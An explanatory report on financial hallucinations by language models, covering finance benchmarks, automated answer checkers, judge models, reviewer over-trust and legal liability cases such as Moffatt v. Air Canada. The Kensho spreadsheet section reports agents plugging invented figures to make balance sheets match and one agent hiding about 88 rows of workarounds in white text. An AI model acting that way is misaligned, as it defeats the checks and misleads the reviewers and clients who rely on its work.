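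Vals AI also reports how often a model passes every check, but gives the best result as 50.88% in one place and 55.79% in another. Either way, the gap between that result and 65.40% consists of answers that had all the essential facts but missed something less important. An analyst could use many of those answers as a starting point.

The best model for each kind of work scored 84.8% on earnings analysis and 74.5% on disclosures, but only 52.0% on comparing companies' valuations and 34.5% on financial modeling, where more steps depend on each other.

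The reference answers are again open to doubt. One question is whether the health insurer Centene had to pay rebates to policyholders in 2025 or 2020. Insurers owe rebates when they spend too little of their premiums on medical care. One answer that passed every check was "no", because Centene's overall spending exceeded the minimum. Yet it also included the facts that the minimum applies to individual plans and that Centene had recorded $294 million at the end of 2025 for plans that fell short. By that evidence, the answer to the question as written is yes.

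Vals AI has since replaced this version with v2.1, which contributes to a broader ranking, the *Vals Index*. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on that index with 70.06% on November 25, 2026. That score also covers coding, legal and tax work, so it cannot be compared with the 65.40%.

### FrontierFinance from Samaya AI: mostly incomplete answers

Two unrelated tests published in 2026 share the name FrontierFinance. The one by Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues comes from Samaya AI, which builds research agents for finance. It has 220 research requests and 11,543 items that the answers should contain, or about 52 per request. The simplest request is for the number of employees at US Steel. One of the hardest, with 300 items, is for a ranking of large biotechnology companies by how much analysts' price targets differ, followed by an analysis of the top company's share price and investors.

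Three judge models vote on whether an answer contains each item, and the score is the average share of items present. Claude Fable 5 scored highest among general models with 49.2%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 46.8% and Kimi K3 with 46.4%. These models used the tools from Finance Agent v2. Samaya AI's system scored 56.0% with its own tools and data.

A score of 49.2% means that Claude Fable 5's answers omitted or got wrong about half of the items experts wanted, not that half of what it wrote was false. Its answers averaged about 1,750 tokens, and at that length an answer to the biotechnology request would have fewer than six tokens for each item. The agents also had a 300-second limit. Claude Fable 5 scored 57.6% on the items experts considered essential, so it omitted or got wrong many important points as well as minor ones.

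This scoring also measures hallucination poorly because it doesn't separately penalize false statements. An answer could contain all the required items along with ten invented ones and still score 100%. For open-ended requests, Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues acknowledge that two analysts screening for promising companies may choose different ones for good reasons, but only the choices on the experts' list earn points. The best system scored just 33% on such requests.

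Samaya AI's lead over the other systems also warrants some caution, because the company selected the 220 public requests from a pool of more than 4,500 and kept the rest partly for its own development work. Its system may therefore suit this style of request better than competitors' systems do.

### FrontierFinance from Kensho: unreliable spreadsheets

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can build financial models, the linked spreadsheets that bankers use to value companies and plan deals. Most of its authors work at S&P Global or its AI subsidiary, Kensho. Each of the 25 tasks requires a complete spreadsheet based on company filings. One task calls for a model of a buyout of the video game company Electronic Arts, funded mostly with borrowed money, and a presentation for investors.

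Early errors are especially damaging in a financial spreadsheet because thousands of cells depend on one another. Suppose a company will generate $400 million in cash next year, growing by 3% a year indefinitely. A simple formula for its value is that cash flow divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. The company is worth $6.7 billion at a discount rate of 9% and $8 billion at 8%, so entering 8% instead of 9% in one cell would add $1.3 billion to the valuation.

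Finance professionals graded ten of the tasks, using detailed scoring guides, and noted which spreadsheets would take longer to repair than to rebuild.

| Who built the spreadsheet | Average score | Average time | Better to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 77.2% | 18.3 hours | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 1.0 hours | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 0.7 hours | 6 of 10 |

GPT-5.4 came within about six points of the experts and beat them on three of the ten tasks. With so few tasks, the averages are rough, and newer models would probably do better.

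Some faults were omissions, such as missing checks, or fixed numbers in place of formulas, which kept the spreadsheet from updating. Others were closer to hallucination, with agents sometimes putting made-up values among correct ones. In several cases they invented an implausible figure to make the two sides of a balance sheet equal, which defeats the purpose of checking that they match. One agent hid about 88 rows of workaround calculations in white text, where a reviewer was unlikely to see them.

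The human experts tended instead to make simplistic forecasts, for example by keeping a cost at the same percentage of sales without explaining why. Their formulas worked, though, and a reviewer could follow them.

Krumdick and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge model on all 25 tasks. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 83.0%, both well above the experts' marks on the ten tasks they graded. Although the judge had the same scoring guides as the experts, it consistently overrated the agents' spreadsheets.

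## Checking an answer before anyone relies on it

In the Kensho spreadsheet test, a judge model scored the agents' work too highly even though it had the experts' scoring guides. Software can run checks that depend less on a model's judgment. It can confirm that a quotation is genuine, repeat a calculation, or compare its inputs with the tagged figures in the company's filing. The table applies these three checks to replies about Harrow Tools' operating margin for 2025, which is 504 ÷ 4,200, or 12.0%.

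| Reply | Page and quotation | Repeated calculation | Filed facts and formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0%, from an invented income of 546 | Caught | Passes | Caught |
| 12.3%, from the right inputs | Passes | Caught | Caught |
| 12.9%, with revenue from 2024 | Passes | Passes | Caught |
| 40.0%, with gross profit as the income | Passes | Passes | Caught |
| 12.0%, "because steel became cheaper" | Passes | Passes | Passes |
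| 12.0%, from statements Harrow later withdrew | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A judge model or a person could notice that nothing in the filing supports the steel explanation. Someone would have to look at a later filing to find out about the withdrawn statements.

### A page and a quotation

First, a program searches the cited page for the model's quotation, as in Nandula's test. A match proves that the passage exists and contains the digits, but about 15% of the answers that passed in that test were wrong, usually because the model gave the wrong scale or used the wrong column.

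A more exact citation makes it easier for a person to finish checking an answer. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that cites single table cells, such as the cell where the operating income row meets the fiscal 2024 column in a particular table. To do this, the software has to keep each table's structure when it splits up the filing. Without that step, 23% of the citations pointed to the wrong cell.

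### Repeating the calculation

Software that repeats a calculation using the model's own inputs and formula can check only the arithmetic. Only two of the 190 wrong answers in *FinVerify* were arithmetic or sign errors, so this check would have caught very few of them.

FinGround chooses the formula separately. It splits an answer into individual claims and sorts them into six types, including plain figures, dates, comparisons and calculated figures. For a calculated figure, it picks one of 47 formula templates, takes the inputs from table cells and allows a difference of 0.5%. An answer could therefore give Harrow's margin as anything from 11.94% to 12.06%. The system then rewrites claims that the evidence contradicts or does not support.

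In a test on 1,200 answers, FinGround's detector found 90% of the false claims, and 93% of the claims it flagged were false. It found only 71% of the false figures that were within 5% of the correct value, which are the ones a reader is least likely to notice.

Removing false claims improved accuracy only slightly. On FinanceBench, 4.9% of claims were contradicted or unsupported with FinGround, compared with 22.4% with GPT-4o reasoning step by step, but accuracy was 67.9% with FinGround and 65.2% with GPT-4o. Rewriting also introduced a new error into about 4% of the claims that Guo and colleagues reviewed.

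### Comparing the answer with filed facts

XBRL tags let software check what a number refers to as well as its digits. Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, use them in four steps:

1. A language model proposes the measure, period, unit, inputs and formula that the question requires.
2. Software looks up each input among the company's tagged facts and uses the filed value.
3. The software accepts a formula only from a source that does not depend on the answer. This can be the question, the filing's text, a list of standard definitions, or the company's own tagged record of which items add up to which totals.
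4. Z3, a program that tests whether a set of mathematical statements can all be true together, compares the result with the model's answer.

Z3 receives three conditions, and all of them must hold:

*x*ᵢ = filed valueᵢ, for every input *i*

*c* = *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

|*c* − *v*| ≤ *τ*

Here *f* is the formula, *c* is the value it gives, *v* is the value the model reported, and *τ* is the tolerance for rounding. For Harrow, the inputs are 504 and 4,200, so *c* is 12.0%. A reported margin of 12.9% does not meet all three conditions, so VeriFin rejects it. If the software cannot find an input or a formula, it abstains.

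Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on answers from six models to three sets of questions. In all 18 combinations, it accepted no answer that they knew to be wrong. The evidence is stronger where VeriFin accepted more answers. It accepted 560 of GPT-5.5's answers on one set, which puts the share of right answers above 99% with 95% confidence. On FinanceBench, it accepted only ten answers from each of two small models, and the same calculation gives a lower limit of 69% for each. Hall and colleagues also left out answers whose correctness they could not settle.

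The strongest results come from XBRLFiling, a set of 600 questions about totals in 10-Ks. Hall and colleagues built it from the companies' own records of which items add up to which totals, and VeriFin uses the same records, so the questions suit the method unusually well. When VeriFin has the filed inputs and the formula, it calculates the right answer itself, and a firm could use that answer instead of the model's.

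VeriFin works less well on questions written for other purposes. It abstained on 30% of GPT-5.5's answers to 67 numerical FinanceBench questions. It also rejected some correct answers, in one case because it compared a fiscal 2025 figure with facts for fiscal 2026. If a company has tagged a figure wrongly, as with the $8 billion public float, VeriFin will check answers against the wrong number.

### FinVerify's five checks

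Guan, Chen and colleagues built FinVerify, a system that combines VeriFin's approach with other checks. They began by sorting the causes of the 190 wrong answers into five categories, each with its own check.

| Check | What the software tests | A Harrow answer that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Whether the cited documents were public by the date in question | A January valuation that cites a 10-K filed in February |
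| Source | Whether the numbers appear in the evidence and match the filed facts | Revenue of $4,300 million |
| Comparability | Whether periods, units, companies and accounting bases match | 2025 income divided by 2024 revenue |
| Accounting | Whether the calculation is right and the totals add up | 504 ÷ 4,200 = 12.3% |
| Definition | Whether the formula fits the measure in the question | Gross profit used for operating margin |

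A language model first extracts the measure, the inputs and a quotation for each input. Software discards any quotation it cannot find in the evidence. Fixed rules then determine which checks apply, so the model cannot skip one.

FinVerify accepts an answer only if it passes every applicable check, and rejects it if any check proves a violation. If no check proves a violation but at least one cannot finish, FinVerify abstains. It therefore doesn't reject an answer merely because evidence is missing, but it also doesn't accept an answer with a missing source, even if the calculation is correct.

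One of the questions was about Texas Instruments' total current assets in fiscal 2025. The model answered $8,946 million, and FinVerify's language model found four items in the filing that add up to exactly that:

3,225 + 1,656 + 1,963 + 2,102 = 8,946

The sources, dates, units and arithmetic were correct. But the company's tagged record lists five items under total current assets, and the fifth, inventories of $4,804 million, brings the total to $13,750 million. The tolerance was $1.375 million, so no reading of the answer could satisfy the conditions, and FinVerify rejected it.

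### How many right answers FinVerify rejected

Guan and colleagues compared FinVerify with a judge model on five sets of answers. Two measures are needed to understand the results:

precision = right answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

coverage = answers accepted or rejected ÷ all answers

Precision measures how far a user can trust an accepted answer. Coverage falls each time the checker abstains. A checker can score well on both and still reject many correct answers, so the table lists those rejections separately. The multi-step answers come from agents that used five models to analyze companies.

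| Answers | Checker | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Abstained | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling (600) | FinVerify | 484 | 1 | 17 | 4 | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| | Judge | 254 | 4 | 247 | 3 | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| FinanceBench (67) | FinVerify | 29 | 4 | 6 | 17 | 87.9% | 74.6% |
| | Judge | 23 | 10 | 22 | 0 | 69.7% | 100% |
| Multi-step (357) | FinVerify | 69 | 21 | 65 | 67 | 76.7% | 81.2% |
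| | Judge | 155 | 120 | 12 | 1 | 56.4% | 99.7% |
| FinQA (600) | FinVerify | 397 | 49 | 46 | 83 | 89.0% | 86.2% |
| | Judge | 150 | 26 | 333 | 24 | 85.2% | 96.0% |
| TAT-QA (600) | FinVerify | 501 | 43 | 13 | 39 | 92.1% | 93.5% |
| | Judge | 203 | 15 | 338 | 5 | 93.1% | 99.2% |

On XBRLFiling, FinVerify and the judge both accepted very few wrong answers. FinVerify's main advantage was that it rejected fewer right answers, 17 compared with the judge's 247, which was about half of the right answers. FinVerify also did slightly better than VeriFin on the same 600 answers, accepting 29 more right answers and one more wrong one.

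The FinanceBench comparison is much less certain because each checker accepted only 33 answers. The 95% intervals for precision are about 73% to 95% for FinVerify and 53% to 83% for the judge. FinVerify accepted four answers that were marked wrong, but they may not all be wrong. In one, the model gave 20.0 where the reference answer was "approximately $20 billion".

On the multi-step answers, FinVerify cut the number of accepted wrong answers from 120 to 21. But it accepted only 69 of the 167 right ones, and nearly a quarter of the answers it accepted were wrong. This result is probably too favorable, because Guan and colleagues designed the five checks around the same 190 wrong answers they used in the test. They acknowledge this, and a fair test would need new questions.

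The judge also had less evidence, because only FinVerify could use the full SEC filings for XBRLFiling and FinanceBench and the 10-K tables behind the multi-step answers. On FinQA and TAT-QA, where neither checker had filed facts, their precision differed by less than four points, and the judge's was higher on one of the two. This suggests that much of FinVerify's gain in precision comes from the filed facts rather than the rules. FinVerify was of little use on TAT-QA, where it rejected four wrong answers and 13 right ones.

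### What judge models miss

A judge model receives the question, some evidence, the answer and grading instructions. Its verdict is a prediction and proves nothing by itself, but the model can assess claims that no formula can check, such as the steel explanation.

Patronus AI, the company behind FinanceBench, also released Lynx, an early model specialized for judging answers. Lynx passes an answer that neither contradicts the supplied document nor adds to it. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) reported in *Lynx* that the model beat GPT-4o on HaluBench, a test of 15,000 examples that they also built. Lynx's training data included FinanceBench, so *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) leaves out Lynx's results on those questions.

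How often a judge misses an error depends heavily on the type of error. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) generated nine kinds of false answers about SEC filings, including wrong figures, wrong dates and invented regulations. Their judge missed 5% of one kind and 47% of another. It caught small changes to a right answer more reliably than large ones. An improved version classified 95.6% of the examples correctly, but its prompt included the correct answer, which a firm checking a new reply would not have.

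A judge may also rely on features of an answer that have nothing to do with the evidence, such as its length. In the dataset that Chen, Zhu and Wang started from, the false answers averaged 77 words and the faithful ones 35. A judge that simply marked long answers as false would score fairly well on that dataset but badly on a bank's real questions.

The FinVerify tests used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge throughout, but its errors varied with the kind of answer. It rejected 69% of the right answers on FinQA, which are mostly single numbers, and accepted 63% of the wrong multi-step answers. For the multi-step answers, it read the agents' full working, which may have made wrong conclusions look well supported. A firm therefore cannot assume that a judge's error rate on one kind of answer will hold for another.

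Clear criteria help a judge grade more like an expert. In the Kensho test, Krumdick and colleagues found that the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts' rose from 0.20 to 0.63 when the judge had a scoring guide. Jiang and colleagues report about 90% agreement between a weighted group of judges and human graders on Fin-RATE, although they chose the weights to maximize that agreement.

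Experts do not always agree with each other either. In *ICBCBench* (2026), experts who graded financial reports had a pairwise agreement rate of 0.71, and judge models agreed with the experts at least as well. For high-risk uses in finance, *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends calibrating a judge model against human-rated examples and having specialists recheck it periodically.

### Whether models find planted errors

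In two tests from 2026, models had to find errors deliberately placed in documents. This is harder than checking one answer because the model is not told where to look.

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested whether 14 models could detect errors in simplified financial statements from 43 large US companies. The main comparison had 43 clean sets of statements and 62 with one altered figure. Nine of the models flagged at least 95% of the clean sets as wrong. Seven of those nine, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged every clean set and all 62 altered ones, the same result as a program that always answers "error".

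Most of the false alarms came from correct arithmetic on incomplete tables. GPT-4.1 added up Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The simplified statement omitted the other current assets. The prompt was part of the problem, because it listed relationships to check but included no note that some lines might be missing.

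Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, found all 62 errors and raised no false alarms. But some of the altered figures were easy to spot because they had decimals in a statement of whole millions. When Panda rounded them, the model found 79% of the errors.

Even that result may not be good enough for routine screening. The model raised no false alarms in 43 clean sets of statements, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 8%. At that rate, if 10 of every 1,000 sets contained an error, the model would find about 8 of them and raise about 80 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven would be real.

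Fixed rules can also miss errors or raise false alarms. A program with 15 accounting rules raised no false alarms but found only 53% of the errors in the full collection. With 30 rules, it found all the errors but flagged every error-free set too.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinED-Bench, built from 973 mostly Chinese documents, such as research reports and contracts. A model had to quote the faulty passage and name the type of error. GPT-4o had the highest F1 score, 48%. On a separate set of 56 English documents, GPT-5 scored 53%. Two second-year finance students scored 64% on 100 of the Chinese documents.

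GPT-4o found 57% of the errors that required reasoning, such as a total that did not match its parts, while the students found 44%. But 85% of the students' flags were right, compared with 28% of GPT-4o's. A person who used GPT-4o as a first reader would find more errors but would have to dismiss about five false alarms for every two real errors. Newer models probably do better than GPT-4o, but the students were not experienced reviewers either.

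### Human review and over-trust

A person can use every other check and can also look outside the filing, ask what the question meant, and notice when an answer makes no business sense. But a person has limited time and attention. The students in FinED-Bench knew they were looking for errors and still missed 39% to 56% of them, depending on the type.

Guo and colleagues tried FinGround for four weeks with 24 analysts at a financial firm, who asked 1,847 questions about 43 filings. The analysts said that citations to a table cell let them check a figure in seconds instead of minutes. They most valued one-line explanations of a conflict that showed the source's figure next to the answer's. These are opinions from one firm without a comparison group, but the time saving is plausible because the analyst no longer has to search the page.

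The analysts reported 27 errors that FinGround had missed, 15 of them involving calculated figures. The true number is probably higher, since nobody could report an error that both the system and the analyst missed. Guo and colleagues worry that analysts who come to trust the system will check less on their own. Their trial did not test this, which would have required planting errors and comparing how many the analysts caught in the first and last weeks.

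Good checkers may worsen reviewers' tendency to trust answers too much. On XBRLFiling, someone reviewing the answers FinVerify accepted would see 484 right ones for each wrong one, and few people stay alert through hundreds of correct figures. A firm could test whether its reviewers still catch errors by occasionally planting a known one among the accepted answers.

Reviewers can also concentrate on answers a checker did not accept. That leaves 115 of 600 answers to review on XBRLFiling. On the multi-step answers, it leaves 267 of 357, and 21 of the 90 answers that pass without review are wrong. A random sample of accepted answers would quickly distinguish the two cases. A sample of 20 would almost certainly contain a wrong answer if the error rate were 23%, but would have only about a 4% chance of containing one if the rate were 0.2%.

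### When checking costs more than the model saves

Suppose an analyst needs *m* minutes to answer a question by hand and *c* minutes to check the model's answer, and that a share *p* of the answers are wrong and have to be redone. Checking every answer saves time only if

*c* + *p* × *m* < *m*, or *c* < (1 − *p*) × *m*

If a question takes ten minutes by hand and the analyst has to redo the 15% of answers that are wrong, the model saves time on average only if each check takes less than eight and a half minutes. A check might take one minute if the answer links to the right table cell. It might take nine if the analyst has to open the filing, find the statement and redo the division, and using the model would then be slower than working by hand. These figures assume that the check finds every error.

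A firm could instead use the accepted answers without review and answer the rest by hand. Each accepted answer then saves *m* minutes, and a share of them, 1 − precision, causes a loss. The firm comes out ahead if an average undetected error costs less than

*m* ÷ (1 − precision)

With ten minutes per question, the limits are:

| Answers | FinVerify | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling | 81 hours | 11 hours |
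| FinanceBench | 83 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Multi-step | 43 minutes | 23 minutes |

The 81-hour limit is based on a single wrong answer, and the true limit could be as low as 15 hours. Even so, a firm could reasonably use FinVerify's accepted answers to questions like those in XBRLFiling for most internal work. For multi-step analysis, an error that takes an hour to repair cancels the benefit, and an error in a published valuation or a loan decision could do far more damage than that. The computing cost hardly matters in comparison, since Guo and colleagues put FinGround's at $0.003 per question.

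These limits also assume that the firm is free to skip the review, which a legal duty to supervise may not allow.

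## How a wrong figure causes loss and who can be sued

A wrong figure causes a loss only when someone acts on it, usually by using it in a valuation, a loan decision, a client report or a published document. Suppose a private equity firm is considering buying Pell Foods, an invented company, and asks a model for its EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization). The figure in the filing is $204 million, but the model outputs $240 million and nobody checks the filing. The firm values food companies at 12 times EBITDA, and its bank will lend four times EBITDA toward the purchase.

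| USD millions | Right figure | Wrong figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBITDA | 204 | 240 | 36 |
| Value at 12 times EBITDA | 2,448 | 2,880 | 432 |
| Loan at 4 times EBITDA | 816 | 960 | 144 |

Two swapped digits add $432 million to the valuation, but the firm has lost nothing yet. If the seller accepts $2,700 million, the firm overpays by $252 million by its own method. If another buyer outbids it, the firm loses only what it spent on its bid. If it would have paid $2,700 million even with the right figure, perhaps because it expected to cut Pell's costs, the error did not cause the overpayment. The bank has lent 4.7 times EBITDA instead of four, but it loses money only if Pell fails to repay.

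Whether the firm can sue depends on where the figure came from. If its own analyst asked the model, the firm bears the loss unless it has a claim against the model's provider. *When AI Gets It Wrong*, by the US law firm Barclay Damon, notes that hallucinations in forecasts and plans can do serious harm inside a company without immediately making it liable to outsiders. If an adviser supplied the figure, the firm could sue the adviser. If the seller supplied it, the firm could claim misrepresentation after the deal closes, as Bloomberg Government's *AI's Due Diligence Applications Need Rigorous Human Oversight* describes.

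Accountants would normally check EBITDA before a purchase this large. A wrong figure is more likely to go unnoticed in a small loan or a routine client report, where one person may do all the work.

### Deloitte's refund and KPMG's withdrawn report

In the best-documented case so far, the consulting and accounting firm Deloitte refunded part of its fee to Australia's employment department. The department hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review a computer system that automates welfare penalties. CFO Dive put the contract at about A$440,000. Deloitte's July 2025 report cited research papers that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment, according to Fortune (2025).

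The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations demanded that Deloitte repay the final installment of its contract, A$97,587.11 or about 22% of the contract's value, according to letters the department released. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI tools to analyze computer code. Deloitte had also used generative AI to summarize a court case and complete citations, and it acknowledged that this had probably contributed to the errors in its report. The department argued that the final payment depended on a report of professional quality, and that Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte repaid the money.

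The department only had to show that it had not received the work it was paying for, not that it had relied on a false statement or lost money as a result. The case is therefore of little use for judging liability for a wrong figure. The known errors were in references and a case summary, and Deloitte stood by its findings and recommendations.

KPMG, another of the four largest accounting firms, withdrew a report on customer experience and AI in June 2026. The bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had told the *Financial Times* that KPMG's descriptions of their use of AI were wrong (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*).

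GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined the report's 45 citations and judged only five accurate. GPTZero identified a likely source for 33 of the 45, and rated 14 of those sources as not supporting KPMG's claim. These 14 include the sources for all four organizations that objected. Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported the claim attached to it. The article about UBS, for example, was real but did not describe the kind of AI that KPMG had attributed to the bank, so someone who checked only that the article existed would have missed the problem.

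GPTZero, which sells a tool for finding invented citations, inferred the use of AI from the pattern of errors. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. The disputed descriptions are a problem for KPMG whether a model or a person wrote them.

The KPMG report also makes the doubtful claim, citing KPMG research, that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority. A KPMG survey published the same month found that 71% called it a top priority. GPTZero concedes that the discrepancy may have an innocent explanation. The report has been withdrawn, but the 55% figure still circulates because news sites have repeated it and chatbots now cite the report.

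Other firms have faced similar accusations. *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reported fake footnotes in PwC's Middle East reports. *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) reported an accusation that a paper from the consulting firm had as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies. These cases concern sources and examples, and the main damage is to the firms' reputations.

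As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a financial figure from a language model causing a proven loss. This is only weak evidence that such losses are rare. A firm that finds an error in its own valuation has little reason to announce it, and firms often settle disputes with clients in private. It is also hard to tell from a spreadsheet whether a model produced a wrong number or an analyst mistyped it. Very large losses would be harder to hide, so they have probably been uncommon so far.

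### What a survey and a consumer test add

Surveys can pick up errors that never become public, but they measure what people believe. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports a survey by Macabacus, which sells checking software to finance teams. In the survey, 62% of respondents believed that an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. Of that group, 46% answered "probably, but no one noticed". About 29% of all respondents were therefore guessing, and about a third of all respondents may have known of an actual error.

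The headline of Macabacus's own press release, *financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client* (2026), overstates the survey result by leaving out internal decision-makers and presenting a belief as fact. The company drew on its 75,000 users, but the coverage doesn't give the number of replies, and people who have had trouble with AI may be more likely to answer. The survey is reasonable evidence that finance professionals worry about undetected errors, but not of how many errors reached clients or what they cost.

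Consumers face a different risk because they often have no colleague to review an answer. Saturn, a British technology firm that serves financial advisers, asked chatbots 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, mortgages and inheritance tax, putting each question to each model five times. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reported that 57% of the answers from 17 current models were wrong or incomplete. The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed 61% of the time.

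Saturn failed 57% of the answers, but "wrong 57% of the time" would be a misleading summary, because it failed any answer that lacked a single required figure, rule, warning or deadline. Omissions made up 55.5% of the failures, so if each failure had one cause, at most about a quarter of all answers failed because they contained something false. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures, or about 3.5% of all answers. That is still a lot for someone deciding what to do with a pension, and an omitted deadline can cost as much as a false one. Saturn also has a commercial interest in the result, since its customers compete with free chatbots for the same consumers.

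### Negligent misrepresentation, element by element

Someone who loses money by relying on a false statement may be able to sue for breach of contract. If no contract covers the statement, the usual claim is for negligent misrepresentation, also called negligent misstatement, which applies to careless false statements. Deliberate ones fall under the law of fraud, including securities fraud.

The best-known chatbot case of this kind is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. In fact, the airline did not allow applications after travel, as another page on its website explained. It refused to refund the difference.

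The tribunal listed five things that Moffatt had to prove:

1. **Duty of care.** Air Canada had to owe Moffatt a duty to take reasonable care. The tribunal found one because the airline was selling a service to a customer.
2. **A false or misleading statement.** An Air Canada employee had already admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading.
3. **Carelessness.** The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It had no evidence about how the chatbot worked or how often it made mistakes.
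4. **Reasonable reliance.** Moffatt had believed the answer, and the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another.
5. **Loss.** Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told customers. The tribunal ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

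Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The tribunal seems to have added the ticket prices incorrectly. The two tickets cost C$794.98 and C$845.38, which total C$1,640.36, but the decision gives C$1,630.36, so the damages should have been C$10 higher.

The decision has little legal weight. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, so other courts do not have to follow it, and neither side had a lawyer. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* predicted that the rules on AI and corporate liability would probably not come from a small-claims court.

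PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* therefore overstates the ruling by saying it established that companies are liable for their AI systems' statements. Air Canada might even have won if it had prepared better. It relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy.

### What courts and lawyers have concluded since

Later rulings have not settled when a company must pay for a false AI answer. Most of them concern damage to reputation, which is covered by different law from financial loss.

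On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for an AI-written search summary that falsely accused a publisher of running subscription scams (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*). Google had argued that users should check the summaries themselves. The court rejected this argument and treated the summary as Google's own content (The Decoder, 2026, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*). The order is an interim injunction, so it stops the statement for now but awards no damages.

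American courts have ruled both for and against AI companies, at different stages of a case. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT had falsely accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The court relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings that it could be wrong, and on the fact that the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. In July 2026, Google failed to end a similar suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). That ruling lets the case continue but does not decide whether Google is liable.

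In January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China dismissed a user's claim against the developer of a chatbot that had invented a university campus, insisted it was real, and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user had sued for nearly 10,000 yuan, according to Sixth Tone. The court reasoned that an AI is not a legal person and that its promise did not bind the company. Gowling WLG, a law firm, describes the court's test as based on fault, so a false answer alone does not make the provider liable.

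For English law, the most detailed guidance is a legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on July 7, 2026. The taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, works to clarify how English law applies to new technology (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement does not bind courts, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects judges to consider it (*AI and liability*, 2026).

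The taskforce concluded that ordinary contract and negligence law can deal with most harm from AI. An AI cannot be liable because it is not a legal person. A company can be liable for a chatbot's careless misstatement if the chatbot made it on the company's behalf or the company adopted it, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. Young (2026), in *When chatbots mislead*, finds the law harder to apply, because the traditional rules on misrepresentation assume that a human meant to say something. This assumption is a bigger obstacle for fraud, which depends on a person's state of mind, than for negligence, where a court can ask whether the company took enough care with its system.

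### A bank's chatbot and an analyst's report

Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a shop owner that the charge for repaying her $400,000 loan early is 1%, when it is 3%. She repays it and takes a cheaper loan that saves her $6,000 in interest. The bank charges her $12,000 instead of the $4,000 she expected. Damages for misrepresentation aim to put her where she would have been without the false statement. She would have kept the old loan, so her loss is the $12,000 charge minus the $6,000 she saved in interest, which is $6,000. Awarding her the $8,000 difference between the two charges would instead put her where she would have been if the statement had been true.

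In the Pell case, suppose an advisory firm's analyst got the wrong EBITDA from a model and put it in a report for the buyer. Suppose also that an investor who was not the firm's client read the report and bought shares in Pell.

| Element | Shop owner against the bank | Buyer against the advisory firm | Investor against the advisory firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Likely | Likely | Doubtful |
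| False statement | 1% instead of 3% | $240 million instead of $204 million | $240 million instead of $204 million |
| Carelessness | Depends on how the bank tested the chatbot | Likely if nobody opened the filing | Likely if nobody opened the filing |
| Reasonable reliance | Likely | Open to dispute if the buyer had the filing | Open to dispute, since the filing was public |
| Loss | $6,000 | $252 million | Depends on the share price |

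The investor's main difficulty is proving that the defendant owed them a duty of care. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Britain's highest court held that a company's auditors owed no duty to investors who used the audited accounts to decide whether to buy its shares. Judges worry that, without this limit, one careless report could make its author liable to an unlimited number of strangers. An analyst who published the wrong figure to the whole market could raise the same objection.

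A court would consider what a competent bank or analyst would have done, so not every mistake counts as careless. Cheap automated checks like FinGround's make it harder to justify doing none. In the Macabacus survey, only 23% of firms had a full set of safeguards, including accuracy checks and a structured review, and a claimant could point to missing safeguards. The taskforce also warned that professionals could be negligent for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it.

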